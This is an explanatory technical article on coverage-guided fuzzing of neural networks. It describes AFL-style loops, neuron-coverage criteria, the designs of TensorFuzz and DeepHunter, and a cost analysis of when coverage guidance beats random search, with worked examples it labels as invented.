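# Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks, and whether guidance beats random search

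## What coverage-guided fuzzing is and what changes when the program is a neural network

Coverage-guided fuzzing tests software by running it on a very large number of slightly altered inputs. The testing tool, called a fuzzer, starts from a few example inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on the results, and keeps any changed input that makes the program do something new. It then changes the kept inputs further. Programmers have long used the method to find crashes and security holes in ordinary code. In 2018 several research groups applied it to neural networks, recording the numbers inside the network instead of which code had run. Researchers still disagree about how much this record helps, compared with changing inputs at random or calculating the changes from the network itself.

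### The loop in ordinary software

A seed is an input that the fuzzer starts from, or has kept and may change again. The seeds it currently holds form its corpus, which some tools call the queue. A mutation is a change to a seed, such as flipping a few bits in a file, replacing a block, or splicing two files together. The fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the program's response counts as a failure. The usual oracle for ordinary code is crude and takes little computation. It counts a crash or a hang as a failure.

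Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), which Michal Zalewski originally wrote, runs roughly this loop:

1. Load the user's example files into the queue.
2. Take the next file and trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
3. Mutate the file many times and run the program on each result.
4. If a mutated file causes a jump between two places in the code that no earlier file caused, add it to the queue.
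5. Go back to step 2.

When the programmer compiles the program, AFL inserts small instructions that record which jumps each run makes. It adds newly found inputs to its queue without automatically replacing the old ones. According to *Technical Details*, in the documentation of AFL's successor AFL++, this lets the search explore several unrelated features of a file format side by side.

Much of the advantage over blind mutation comes from saving inputs that make partial progress. The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, has a toy function that crashes only if the input begins with "HI!", and that checks the three characters one after another. A random string of three bytes matches about once in 16.8 million tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the characters one at a time. An input that begins with H takes a new branch, so the fuzzer saves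 it and can then mutate it until the second character is I. In the documentation's example log, the fuzzer starts with an empty corpus, coverage rises four times, and the last entry before the crash is run 1,832.

This depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the function had compared all three characters in a single step, an input beginning with H would have followed the same path as any other wrong input, and the fuzzer would not have kept it. For such cases, libFuzzer has an option that records the values the program compares and treats some new values as new coverage. According to LLVM, this can make the run up to twice as slow and the corpus several times larger. A blind fuzzer could use that extra time to test more inputs.

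### Why code coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a network

A neural network is a function made of layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple fixed function to it, and outputs one number, its activation. A common choice of fixed function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights come from training on data, not from a programmer, and they account for nearly all the difference between a good network and a bad one.

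The code that runs the network is short and repetitive by comparison. It multiplies by a matrix, applies the fixed function, and repeats. It may contain many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which stay the same from one input to the next. The code can therefore run the same lines and take the same branches for two photographs, yet produce different answers.

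In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets (handwritten digits, general photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps). The ten inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code in every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. A fuzzer that saves inputs only when they reach new lines would therefore save almost nothing after its first input.

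### The criteria that replace it

A coverage criterion is a rule that says which internal states of a network count as exercised by a set of inputs. The one that Pei and colleagues proposed, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in the 2017 paper has a "for all" sign where "for at least one" belongs. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and later work such as *RobOT* (2021) states the condition correctly.)

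The same ten inputs that ran every line of code produced neuron coverage between 0.3% and 33.1%. The activation threshold was 0.75, and activations were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 where layers differed in their range of values. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is the much better measure. The results show that neuron coverage has room to rise, which guidance requires, but they are little evidence that raising it is useful. A second experiment addresses usefulness more directly, using a digit classifier with 268 neurons, of which about 84 were active per image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. The set of active neurons therefore carries information about what the network is responding to, but this experiment doesn't show whether it carries information about where the network goes wrong.

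Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. With t at 0.75, the whole test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers. Yet Odena and Goodfellow cite *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sun, Huang and Kroening, as finding that 25 randomly selected MNIST images bring neuron coverage close to 100%. A lower threshold would explain much of the gap, though the networks may also differ. If 25 images cover nearly every neuron, later inputs can add little new coverage to guide a fuzzer.

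Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. They first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, which gives each neuron a normal range. Four of their criteria recur in the fuzzing literature:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's normal range into k equal sections. It is the number of sections that at least one test input lands in, divided by k × |N|.
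- Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the normal range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training value and one above its highest, and the criterion is the share of these 2 × |N| regions that some input reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions: the share of neurons that some input pushes above their highest training value.
- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

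The experiments with the multisection criterion set k, the number of sections per neuron, to 1,000 or 10,000. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 68.5% of one digit classifier's sections when k was 1,000 and 37.2% when k was 10,000, but only 8.6% of its boundary regions.

Ma and colleagues also counted top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most-active neurons across all layers. On two large image classifiers, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns. When practically every input produces a new pattern, a fuzzer that keeps inputs with new patterns keeps almost everything, so the criterion gives it no useful guidance. A useful criterion has to distinguish between more inputs than code coverage does, but fewer than top-k patterns do.

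### A small example by hand

Suppose a network has four neurons, n1 and n2 in its first layer and n3 and n4 in its second. The activations below are invented examples for a seed input A and two mutated inputs, B and C.

| Neuron | Normal range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| n2 | 0 to 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| n3 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| n4 | 0 to 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

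In a network with four neurons, n1 to n4, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 is the fraction of neurons whose activation has exceeded 0.5 on at least one input. Input A activates only n1, so coverage is 1/4. Input B adds n2 and n4, which raises coverage to 3/4. Input C activates none, so coverage stays at 3/4.

Two-section coverage divides each neuron's normal range in half, which gives eight sections. Input A falls in the upper half for n1 and the lower half for the other three neurons, so coverage is 4/8. Input B falls in the same four sections and adds nothing. Input C's value for n3 is outside the normal range and doesn't count toward any section, but its value for n1 falls in the lower half, which is new, so coverage rises to 5/8.

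| Criterion | A | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.5) | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Two-section coverage | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 50% | 50% | 75% |

A fuzzer that uses neuron coverage keeps B and discards C, while one that uses any of the other four criteria keeps C and discards B. The two runs then explore different inputs. "Coverage guidance" is therefore a family of search rules that can keep different inputs from the first step, and a result for one criterion may not hold for another.

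### What counts as a failure

A neural network almost never crashes. A classifier that labels a picture of a school bus "ostrich" has still run normally, and someone has to know what is in the picture to tell that the answer is wrong. A fuzzer produces far too many pictures for a person to label. Testers of ordinary software have a similar problem when they look for errors other than crashes. Google's documentation for AFL suggests some ways to detect such errors automatically, such as reporting an error when two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input. The neural network tools use similar checks.

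The most common check assumes that a small change to the input leaves the right answer the same. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, compare the network's label before and after a barely visible change. If the labels differ, at least one must be wrong, and there is no need to know which. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, allow larger changes such as rotation, blur and altered brightness, within limits that they assume preserve the meaning. *DeepHunter* acknowledges the trade-off: small mutations rarely produce a failure, and large ones produce failures that may mean nothing, because the picture no longer shows what it did. Guo, Jiang and colleagues inspected all 366 failing inputs from *DLFuzz* and found that none had changed identity. This supports the assumption for changes as small as theirs, but not for rotation or blur.

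Another approach, used by Pei and colleagues, is to give the same input to several networks built for the same task and look for disagreement. If one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right, one of them is probably mistaken. This method doesn't assume that a mutated input keeps its label, but it does need several networks, and it misses any error they all share. Odena and Goodfellow use a similar method, comparing a network with a copy that computes at lower numerical precision.

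They also check stated properties, such as that the network should never output "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. That output is the closest thing a network has to a crash, and detecting it requires no judgement about what an image shows, but the check catches only a narrow class of faults. Because the oracle defines what counts as a failure, failure counts from two tools are comparable only if both used the same oracle.

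### From DeepXplore to the first fuzzers

DeepXplore, from May 2017, used the network's derivatives to push inputs towards both disagreement and higher neuron coverage, so it was not a fuzzer in the AFL sense. DeepGauge followed in March 2018 with its finer coverage criteria. Three fuzzers appeared later that year: TensorFuzz in July, DLFuzz in August and DeepHunter in September. Odena and Goodfellow believed TensorFuzz was the first use of coverage-guided fuzzing on neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, April 2025) surveys 89 papers. It describes the field's underlying assumption, that greater coverage makes a test more likely to uncover errors, and lists the link between coverage and testing objectives among the open challenges.

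Coverage guidance is useful if it finds more failures, or different ones, than the alternatives do with the same computing time or number of passes through the network, including the work of measuring coverage. One alternative is unguided mutation, which uses the same seeds and mutations but ignores coverage. The other is gradient-based input generation, which has no real counterpart in ordinary fuzzing. Because a network is a differentiable function, a tester with access to its weights can calculate which small change to an input will most alter the output, and make that change directly instead of mutating the input at random.

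Finding more failures doesn't always mean finding more varied ones. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore from 2,000 MNIST seeds three times with the neuron coverage goal on and three times with it off. With the goal on, the tool found fewer disagreements each time (776 against 871 in the first run), but the failing images lay further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues count this as a gain in diversity, and argue that raw totals mislead because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more. That is a fair objection to raw totals, but they measure diversity by the average pixel distance between a failing image and its seed, and a hundred images can all lie far from their seeds and still fail for the same reason.

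## How TensorFuzz and DeepHunter work

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter both follow AFL's loop, but they look for new activations instead of new jumps in the code. They differ in what they count as new, which seed they mutate next, and how much they let a mutant differ from the image it came from. Most steps in either loop don't use coverage, so a fair random baseline would keep those steps and change only the ones that do.

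### The TensorFuzz loop

TensorFuzz tests networks written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The user supplies at least one seed. The tool restricts itself to inputs that the network could properly receive, which means images of the right size with pixel values in the dataset's range, or text made of characters that occur in the training data. The loop of Odena and Goodfellow then runs as follows:

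1. The input chooser picks a seed from the corpus.
2. The mutator changes the seed at random.
3. The network runs on the mutant and returns two sets of numbers. The coverage arrays hold the activations that the user wants to track. The metadata arrays hold whatever the oracle needs, such as the network's output.
4. The coverage analyzer compares the activations with those of earlier inputs. If they are new, the mutant joins the corpus.
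5. The objective function, which is TensorFuzz's name for the oracle, examines the metadata. If the network has reached the state that the user is looking for, the mutant goes on a list of failures.

The coverage check and the oracle work independently, so a mutant can fail the oracle's check and also join the corpus. The fuzzer may then mutate it again and find more failures nearby. The tool runs mutants in batches because graphics processors can process many inputs in parallel.

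For images, the mutator adds white noise, a separate random number for each pixel, with a variance that the user sets. The user can also limit the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. TensorFuzz measures this distance from the original seed, not from the mutant's parent. If the limit is 0.1 and a pixel starts at 0.50, one mutation may move it to 0.57, but no later mutation can move it past 0.60. Without the limit, small changes can add up until the image no longer shows anything recognizable.

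For text, the mutator deletes a random character, inserts one, or replaces one, each with equal probability. Odena and Goodfellow applied these edits to the opening text that a small language model, trained on Shakespeare, had to continue. The objective function checked whether the continuation repeated a word too often or contained a blacklisted word.

The 2019 conference version of TensorFuzz, by Odena, Goodfellow and two further co-authors, combines the loop with property-based testing. The user states a property that a function should always have, and the tool generates inputs that might violate it. Any property the user can write down can therefore serve as the oracle, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

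### New activations as a matter of distance

For TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow wanted a coverage check that was fast, worked on any network design, and rewarded partial progress. They didn't use neuron coverage or DeepGauge's finer criteria because they thought criteria that treat each neuron separately were too easy to exhaust.

TensorFuzz treats an input's tracked activations as a point with one coordinate per neuron. For each mutant, it finds the nearest stored point and measures the straight-line distance to it. If the distance is greater than a set amount L, TensorFuzz counts the mutant as new.

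In an invented example, the fuzzer tracks both output scores of a two-class classifier, and L is 1. The corpus contains two inputs, with scores (2.0, 0.5) and (0.0, 3.0).

| Mutant, in order of arrival | Scores | Distance to nearest stored point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2.6, 1.1) | 0.85 | discarded |
| Q | (3.0, 1.5) | 1.41 | kept |
| R | (3.4, 1.9) | 0.57 | discarded |

R would have counted as new if it had arrived before Q, because its nearest neighbour would then have been 1.98 away. Once an input is kept, later inputs near it don't count as new, so the search has to go further out to increase coverage.

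Distance also detects combinations of activations that per-neuron criteria miss. Suppose one input gives two neurons the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). These inputs already achieve full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, so a third input that gives (1, 1) adds no coverage, although the network has never had both neurons active at once. The third input's activations are at distance 1 from each of the others, so TensorFuzz would keep it for any L below 1.

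L determines how selective the fuzzer is. If L is close to zero, nearly every mutant counts as new and the corpus fills with trivial variations. No mutant counts as new if L is very large, so the fuzzer keeps mutating its original seeds. A good value depends on the network and the layer, since activations in one layer may be a hundred times larger than in another.

The choice of layer is also left to trial and error. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from tracking only the logits, which are a classifier's scores for each class before it turns them into probabilities, or the layer just before them. A digit classifier has ten logits, and a fuzzer that tracks only these keeps an input when the ten scores form an unfamiliar combination. It detects changes in the inner layers only when they affect the output, whereas coverage is usually understood as a survey of the network's interior.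 Tracking logits may suit the search for numerical errors, which often occur when some value becomes extremely large, because searching for scores ever further from those already seen tends to push them to extremes.

Finding the exact nearest neighbour among many stored points is slow, so TensorFuzz uses FLANN, a library that finds an approximate one. The approximate neighbour is sometimes further away than the true one, and the fuzzer may then keep a mutant that isn't new. Odena and Goodfellow suggest a possibly faster method for future work, a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, which checks only whether some stored point lies within a given distance. It would make the opposite error and sometimes discard a mutant that is new.

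Networks can return slightly different activations for the same input because of random operations or how the processor adds up long lists of numbers. TensorFuzz doesn't correct for this, so if an input produces different coverage on two runs, the corpus holds it twice.

### TensorFuzz's choice of the next seed

Choosing seeds uniformly at random worked acceptably, according to Odena and Goodfellow, but they found it faster to favour recent additions. The probability of choosing seed c_k at time t is

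p(c_k, t) = e^(t_k − t) / Σ e^(t_k − t)

where t_k is the time at which the seed joined the corpus, and the sum runs over all seeds.

If three seeds were added at times 10, 9 and 5, and the current time is 10, the exponentials are e^0 = 1, e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 and e^(−5) ≈ 0.007, which sum to about 1.375. The newest seed therefore has about a 73% chance of being chosen, the middle one 27%, and the oldest 0.5%.

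The probabilities would be the same at time 50. The current time appears in every term and cancels, so a seed loses its advantage only when newer seeds arrive. Odena and Goodfellow explain the rule by saying that a recent input is more likely to yield new coverage and that this advantage fades with time, but under the formula the newest seed keeps its advantage until the fuzzer adds another. They also give no unit of time, which matters because a seed added one unit later is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, whether the unit is a second or a thousand mutations.

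*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes a different rule for how TensorFuzz chooses a seed. In this account, the fuzzer picks with equal probability from a reservoir of six entries, made up of the five newest seeds and one drawn at random from the whole queue. With 100 seeds in the queue, each of the five newest has about a 16.8% chance of being picked, and each of the others about 0.17%.

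The two rules treat old seeds differently. If one seed joins per unit of time and there are 100 seeds, the exponential formula picks one of the five newest 99.3% of the time and almost never picks the oldest. The reservoir rule picks one of the five newest 84% of the time, and the oldest has a 1 in 600 chance. In their 2018 paper, Odena and Goodfellow promised to release the code later, so Vekariya and colleagues may be describing the released program rather than the printed formula. Anyone who reports a comparison with TensorFuzz should state which rule the experiment used.

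Both rules make TensorFuzz search in depth. When it finds an input that produces new activations, it mutates that input and repeats the process, leaving most of the original seeds for later. This makes sense if new activations are progress towards a failure, but if the two have little to do with each other, the tool uses most of its budget on a few arbitrary images.

### The DeepHunter loop

DeepHunter is built for image classifiers, and its mutations resemble changes that a camera might produce. Most of its coverage criteria need each neuron's normal range, so it first has to run the training data through the network, which for MNIST means 60,000 images. This step is done only once per network, but unguided mutation doesn't require it.

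In the 2019 version of Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, the loop runs on single images:

1. Pick a seed from the queue. The initial seeds are images that the network labels correctly.
2. Mutate it with a random transformation.
3. Run the network on the mutant. If the label differs from the seed's, save the mutant as a failure.
4. If the label is the same, check the coverage criterion. Add the mutant to the queue if it covers something new, and discard it otherwise.

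DeepHunter applies the oracle before the coverage check, so a failing image never enters the queue. It therefore doesn't mutate one failure to produce another, as TensorFuzz can, but it can still find many near-identical failures by mutating the same passing seed repeatedly. Xie and colleagues suggest rerunning the passing images in the queue after updating the network, to see whether the new version gets any of them wrong.

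*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an earlier version of DeepHunter, which stores seeds in batches and picks one batch at a time. DeepHunter then uses power scheduling, a technique from ordinary fuzzing, to set how many mutants to generate from each seed.

### Mutations that should leave the label alone

DeepHunter assumes that a mutation doesn't change an input's correct label. This assumption is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way. DeepHunter has to limit its mutations so that the assumption holds.

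DeepHunter has eight transformations. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine transformations, which move or reshape the whole image (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). The fuzzer may change pixel values repeatedly, but it allows at most one affine transformation in an image's whole history, because Xie and colleagues found that repeated affine changes tend to produce invalid images. For example, a 6 rotated by 15 degrees is still a 6, but after twelve such rotations it becomes a 9.

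For changes to pixel values, the 2018 version has a test that uses two measures. The L0 distance between a seed s and its mutant s′ is the number of pixels that differ, and the L-infinity distance is again the largest change to any one pixel, here on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The mutant is valid if

- L∞(s, s′) ≤ 255, when L0(s, s′) < α × size(s)
- L∞(s, s′) ≤ β × 255, otherwise

The tester sets α and β, both between 0 and 1, which let a mutant change a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by a small amount.

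Huawei's version of the fuzzer for MindSpore (2019), its machine-learning framework, uses α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and two per cent of 784 is 15.68, so up to 15 pixels may change by any amount. If 16 or more change, none may change by more than 51. Turning ten black pixels white passes the test, and so does brightening the whole image by 40, but brightening it by 60 fails.

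The test measures only the size of a change, not its effect on meaning. Changing the right fifteen pixels might close the top of an open 4 and make it look like a 9, though random noise is unlikely to hit exactly those pixels. The test also works poorly for affine changes. Moving a white digit one pixel to the left turns many pixels at its edges from black to white, a change of 255, although nobody would read the digit differently. The main limits on affine changes are the restricted size of each change and the rule that allows only one.

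Limits of this kind also exclude some realistic conditions, such as fog, rain and motion blur, which alter the whole image. Vekariya and colleagues wanted to include these conditions, so they dropped the limits from their modified DeepHunter. As a result, they lost an automatic check against images too degraded to have a correct label.

### Interchangeable criteria

DeepHunter lets the tester choose the coverage criterion. The 2018 version offers six criteria, and the 2019 version offers five, which are neuron coverage and the four finer criteria from DeepGauge. For every criterion, the fuzzer records coverage in an array of zeros and ones. The array has one entry per neuron for neuron coverage and k entries per neuron for k-multisection coverage. A mutant increases coverage if it turns any zero into a one.

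For the 268-neuron digit classifier that Pei and colleagues studied, the array would have 268 entries for neuron coverage and 268,000 for multisection coverage with k set to 1,000. Under multisection coverage, DeepHunter keeps a mutant if even one neuron's value lands in a new section. Early in a run, when most of the array is still zero, nearly every mutant is likely to qualify. With neuron coverage, a few images may fill the array, and then no new mutant would qualify. TensorFuzz lets the tester adjust how selective the fuzzer is through the distance L, while in DeepHunter the tester can only switch criteria or adjust their settings.

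### DeepHunter's choice of the next seed

DeepHunter's own scheduling rule favours seeds that it has mutated less often. In the form that Vekariya and colleagues give, the selection probability of seed s is

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ, if g(s) < (1 − p_min) × γ
P(s) = p_min, otherwise

Here g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has mutated seed s, γ sets how quickly the probability falls, and p_min is the minimum probability, which ensures that every seed can still be selected. The 2018 version applies the same rule to batches.

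With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2, a fresh seed has the value 1, a seed mutated 10 times has 0.5, and a seed mutated 16 or more times has 0.2. These values add up to more than 1 across a queue, so they work as weights. The table applies them to the three seeds from the TensorFuzz example, assuming that the fuzzer has mutated the newest seed 16 times, the middle one 10 times, and the oldest never.

| Seed | Added at time | Times mutated | TensorFuzz's formula | DeepHunter's rule, as shares | Uniform choice |
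|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 10 | 16 | 73% | 12% | 33% |
| Middle | 9 | 10 | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| Oldest | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 59% | 33% |

TensorFuzz would keep mutating the newest seed, while DeepHunter would most likely choose the one it has selected less often. DeepHunter can also be set to choose seeds uniformly at random or to use one of two recency rules, taken from TensorFuzz and an earlier tool called DeepTest. A tester can therefore change the schedule without changing the mutations or the coverage criterion.

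DeepHunter's rule spreads effort less evenly than it appears to, because every mutant that joins the queue starts with its own count of zero. If one original image has 50 descendants in the queue and another has none, the fuzzer can choose from 51 entries in the first family and only one in the second, and the newer entries have high weights. Vekariya and colleagues propose Equalized Sampling, which counts mutations by parent seed and skips a seed once its parent's count reaches 100. They are concerned that each original image may lead to different failures, so a fuzzer that neglects most of the images wastes the work of collecting them.

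### What an unguided version would be

In both tools, coverage directly affects only the decision to keep or discard a mutant. It does not influence the random noise, blur and rotation used to create mutants. The oracle compares labels or checks a stated property. The scheduling rules use a seed's arrival time or the number of times the fuzzer has mutated it, not how much coverage it added. Coverage does affect the schedule indirectly, because only mutants that pass the coverage check enter the queue.

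A tester would therefore build an unguided version by replacing only the retention rule. Several replacements are possible, and some make stronger baselines than others.

The simplest random baseline keeps no mutants and always returns to the original seeds. This puts it at a disadvantage because its changes can't accumulate. Suppose each mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. A mutant of an original seed typically differs from it by about 0.1 per pixel. After 25 generations, the typical difference is about 0.5, since the combined size of independent random changes grows with the square root of their number (ignoring the limits on pixel values). A guided fuzzer that keeps its mutants can therefore reach images that this baseline almost never produces. It may find more failures for that reason alone, even if the coverage criterion provides no information about where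 the network goes wrong.

Another way is to keep every mutant that passes the oracle, so changes accumulate. With TensorFuzz's preference for the newest seed, this amounts to a random walk away from the starting image. Without a limit on the total change, it soon produces meaningless images.

A more closely matched unguided baseline saves mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided fuzzer. If the guided run saves one mutant in twenty, so does the unguided run. Both can then build on earlier changes, and any remaining difference comes from which mutants the coverage criterion picks. The unguided run should also spend the time it saves by not measuring coverage on extra mutations.

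DeepHunter has a command-line switch that turns coverage guidance off, so users can run a random baseline without writing new code. Xie and colleagues don't specify whether the tool then keeps every passing mutant or none, so "random" in a results table can refer to quite different baselines.

### Later changes to the loop

Guo and colleagues group input mutation methods into four families: metamorphic transformations like DeepHunter's, gradient-based optimisation, search, and generative models. Several later tools differ from the 2018 fuzzers mainly in how they mutate inputs.

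DeepSmartFuzzer replaces the random choice of mutation with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search treats a series of mutations as a path through a tree. It returns more often to branches that have increased coverage, while still sampling the others. Coverage therefore influences how the tool changes an image as well as whether it keeps the result, so an unguided version would also need a different way of choosing mutations.

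CAGFuzz alters images with a pretrained generative network instead of a fixed list of transformations, and it still uses coverage to decide which altered images to keep. If such a tool finds more failures than DeepHunter, the cause may be the generator rather than the coverage guidance. Only a comparison with random search using the same generator could separate the two effects.

*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) argues that random mutations in the basic loop often produce useless tests that barely raise coverage, even when coverage guides the search. Many-objective search in general pursues many goals at once, and can keep a candidate that does well on only one of them. The 2024 method combines this with a seed selection rule based on how often the fuzzer has picked each seed. It uses a second selection function later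 in a run, when coverage gains have become small.

Guo and colleagues describe two tools that change how seeds are scheduled. CriticalFuzz balances a seed's potential to increase coverage against how often it has already been chosen. DeepController combines a seed's record of triggering coverage with how often it has been chosen and when it was added. Unlike DeepHunter, both use coverage directly to choose the next seed, so removing coverage only from the retention step would leave them partly guided by it.

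### An industrial implementation

Huawei's MindArmour, the security toolkit for MindSpore, includes a fuzzer modelled on DeepHunter. The MindSpore tutorial *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing* demonstrates it on LeNet, a small classifier for MNIST digits. The fuzzer's inclusion in the toolkit is not evidence that coverage guidance improves the results.

The code differs from DeepHunter in ways that affect any comparison. It draws seeds uniformly at random, removes each one from the pool after drawing it, and makes 20 mutants from it by default. Mutants that raise coverage go into the pool. If no mutant did, the run would end after about one turn per original seed, so coverage also affects how long the fuzzer runs. A comparison with an unguided version would therefore have to fix the number of mutants in advance.

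The list of mutations contains DeepHunter's eight transformations and three gradient-based attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. A user who turns on the attacks is combining fuzzing with gradient-based input generation, and a high failure count could come mostly from the attacks.

The validity test also appears to have its two cases reversed. According to the comment in MindSpore's code, a mutant that changes few pixels is valid, and one that changes many must keep each change small. But the code accepts changes of any size when more than 2% of the pixels differ. It also compares each mutant with its immediate parent, so small changes could add up over generations even if the limit were correct. Some of the failures this version reports may therefore be images that no longer match their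 labels.

Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation. For the 20 mutants of one seed, the code calls the coverage routine on the first mutant, then on the first two, then on the first three, up to all 20. The network therefore processes 210 images for coverage, in addition to the 20 it processes for predictions. A more careful implementation could measure coverage during those same 20 passes. With this code, a tester who compared guided and unguided mutation on equal numbers of mutants would give the guided side more than ten times as much computation.

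## Theory: when guidance can beat random search at equal cost

Coverage guidance adds computation to every test, so it beats random search in the same computing time only if it makes each test more productive by a larger factor than it makes each test slower. In ordinary programs, guidance can make each test about a million times more productive.

### A crash behind four characters

The textbook chapter *Greybox Fuzzing* gives an example similar to libFuzzer's "HI!" but slightly longer. Its function checks the input one character at a time and crashes only on "bad!". Each character is one byte, with 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that draws all four bytes at random needs 256⁴ tries on average, or about 4.3 billion.

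*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes fuzzing as a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. If a mutation of seed i takes path j through the program with probability p_ij, reaching that path from that seed takes 1/p_ij mutations on average. Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from four wrong characters, always mutates its newest seed, and replaces one random byte with a random value. To pass the next check, it must pick the right position (1 chance in 4) and the right value (1 chance in 256), so it needs an average of 1,024 mutations per character and 4,096 for the whole word.

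For a word of n characters, random search needs 256ⁿ tries and the guided search needs 256 × n². With eight characters, random search takes about 18 billion billion tries and the guided search takes 16,384. How the fuzzer chooses seeds matters much less. If it picked uniformly among the seeds it had kept, the four-character crash would take 10,240 tries instead of 4,096.

Building on earlier mutants doesn't help by itself. A fuzzer that makes the same one-byte changes, always continues from its latest mutant and ignores coverage also needs about 4.3 billion tries. It will often produce the "b", but nothing makes it keep that byte, so a later change soon overwrites it.

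The size of the steps matters too. If the program compared the characters in pairs, and each mutation replaced a random pair, the guided search would need 262,144 tries. If the program compared all four at once, the fuzzer would only ever mutate its original seed, and one-byte changes to that seed could never produce the crash.

### How much of this holds for a classifier

Guidance beats random search in the example because the crash is rare, the search can approach it in steps, and each step produces new coverage. A classifier's failures only partly meet these conditions.

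How rare failures are depends on the mutation. Strong blur or a large rotation changes the label of many images, so random mutation finds plenty of failures. Most classifiers not trained to resist small perturbations also have a label-changing image very close to almost any photograph, but small random noise seldom finds it. For example, if a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, a step in a random direction typically changes the score by only 1/√784, or 1/28, as much as a step of the same length along the weights. A gradient-based method can calculate the direction of the weights, so the rarity of failures under small noise is an argument for gradients at least as much as for coverage.

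A classifier does allow gradual progress. Its margin is the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label, and a mutation can shrink the margin without closing it. But the margin varies continuously, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a step. AFL has a similar problem with loops, which it solves by grouping counts into powers of two. Böhme and colleagues explain that AFL keeps an input that makes some jump twice when earlier inputs made it once, but discards one that makes the jump 102 times when an earlier input made it 101 times. A tester who sets TensorFuzz's distance L or DeepHunter's number of sections makes the same kind of choice, with less information to base it on.

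The analogy is weakest in linking coverage to progress. In the four-character program, an input can't reach the crash without passing the earlier checks, and a mutant that loses the "b" never covers a new branch. In a classifier, a mutant that shrinks the margin from 3 to 2 and one that widens it to 4 may both produce new activations, in which case the fuzzer keeps both. A failure also may not need new activations. A 4 that the network misclassifies as a 9 can produce activations much like those of genuine 9s, which the seeds may already have covered. Correlation studies test whether coverage gains predict failures anyway.

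Numerical errors resemble the four-character crash more closely, because they can be rare and TensorFuzz's search for unfamiliar activations tends to lead towards them.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an unguided test costs c and fails with probability p, while a guided test costs c(1 + o) and fails with probability q. The overhead o covers everything that guidance adds, such as recording activations and comparing them with earlier ones. With a total budget B, the expected numbers of failures are

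unguided: p × B/c

guided: q × B/(c(1 + o))

Guidance finds more failures only if q/p > 1 + o.

The table uses invented numbers: a budget of 10,000 unguided tests and an overhead of 50%, which leaves the guided fuzzer 6,667 tests.

| Failure | p | q | Expected failures, unguided | Expected failures, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 12% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

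With the common failure, guidance makes each test 20% more productive but still loses to random search. If both had run the same number of tests, guidance would have won, 1,200 to 1,000. With the rare failure, guidance would still win if each guided test took ten times as much compute as an unguided one.

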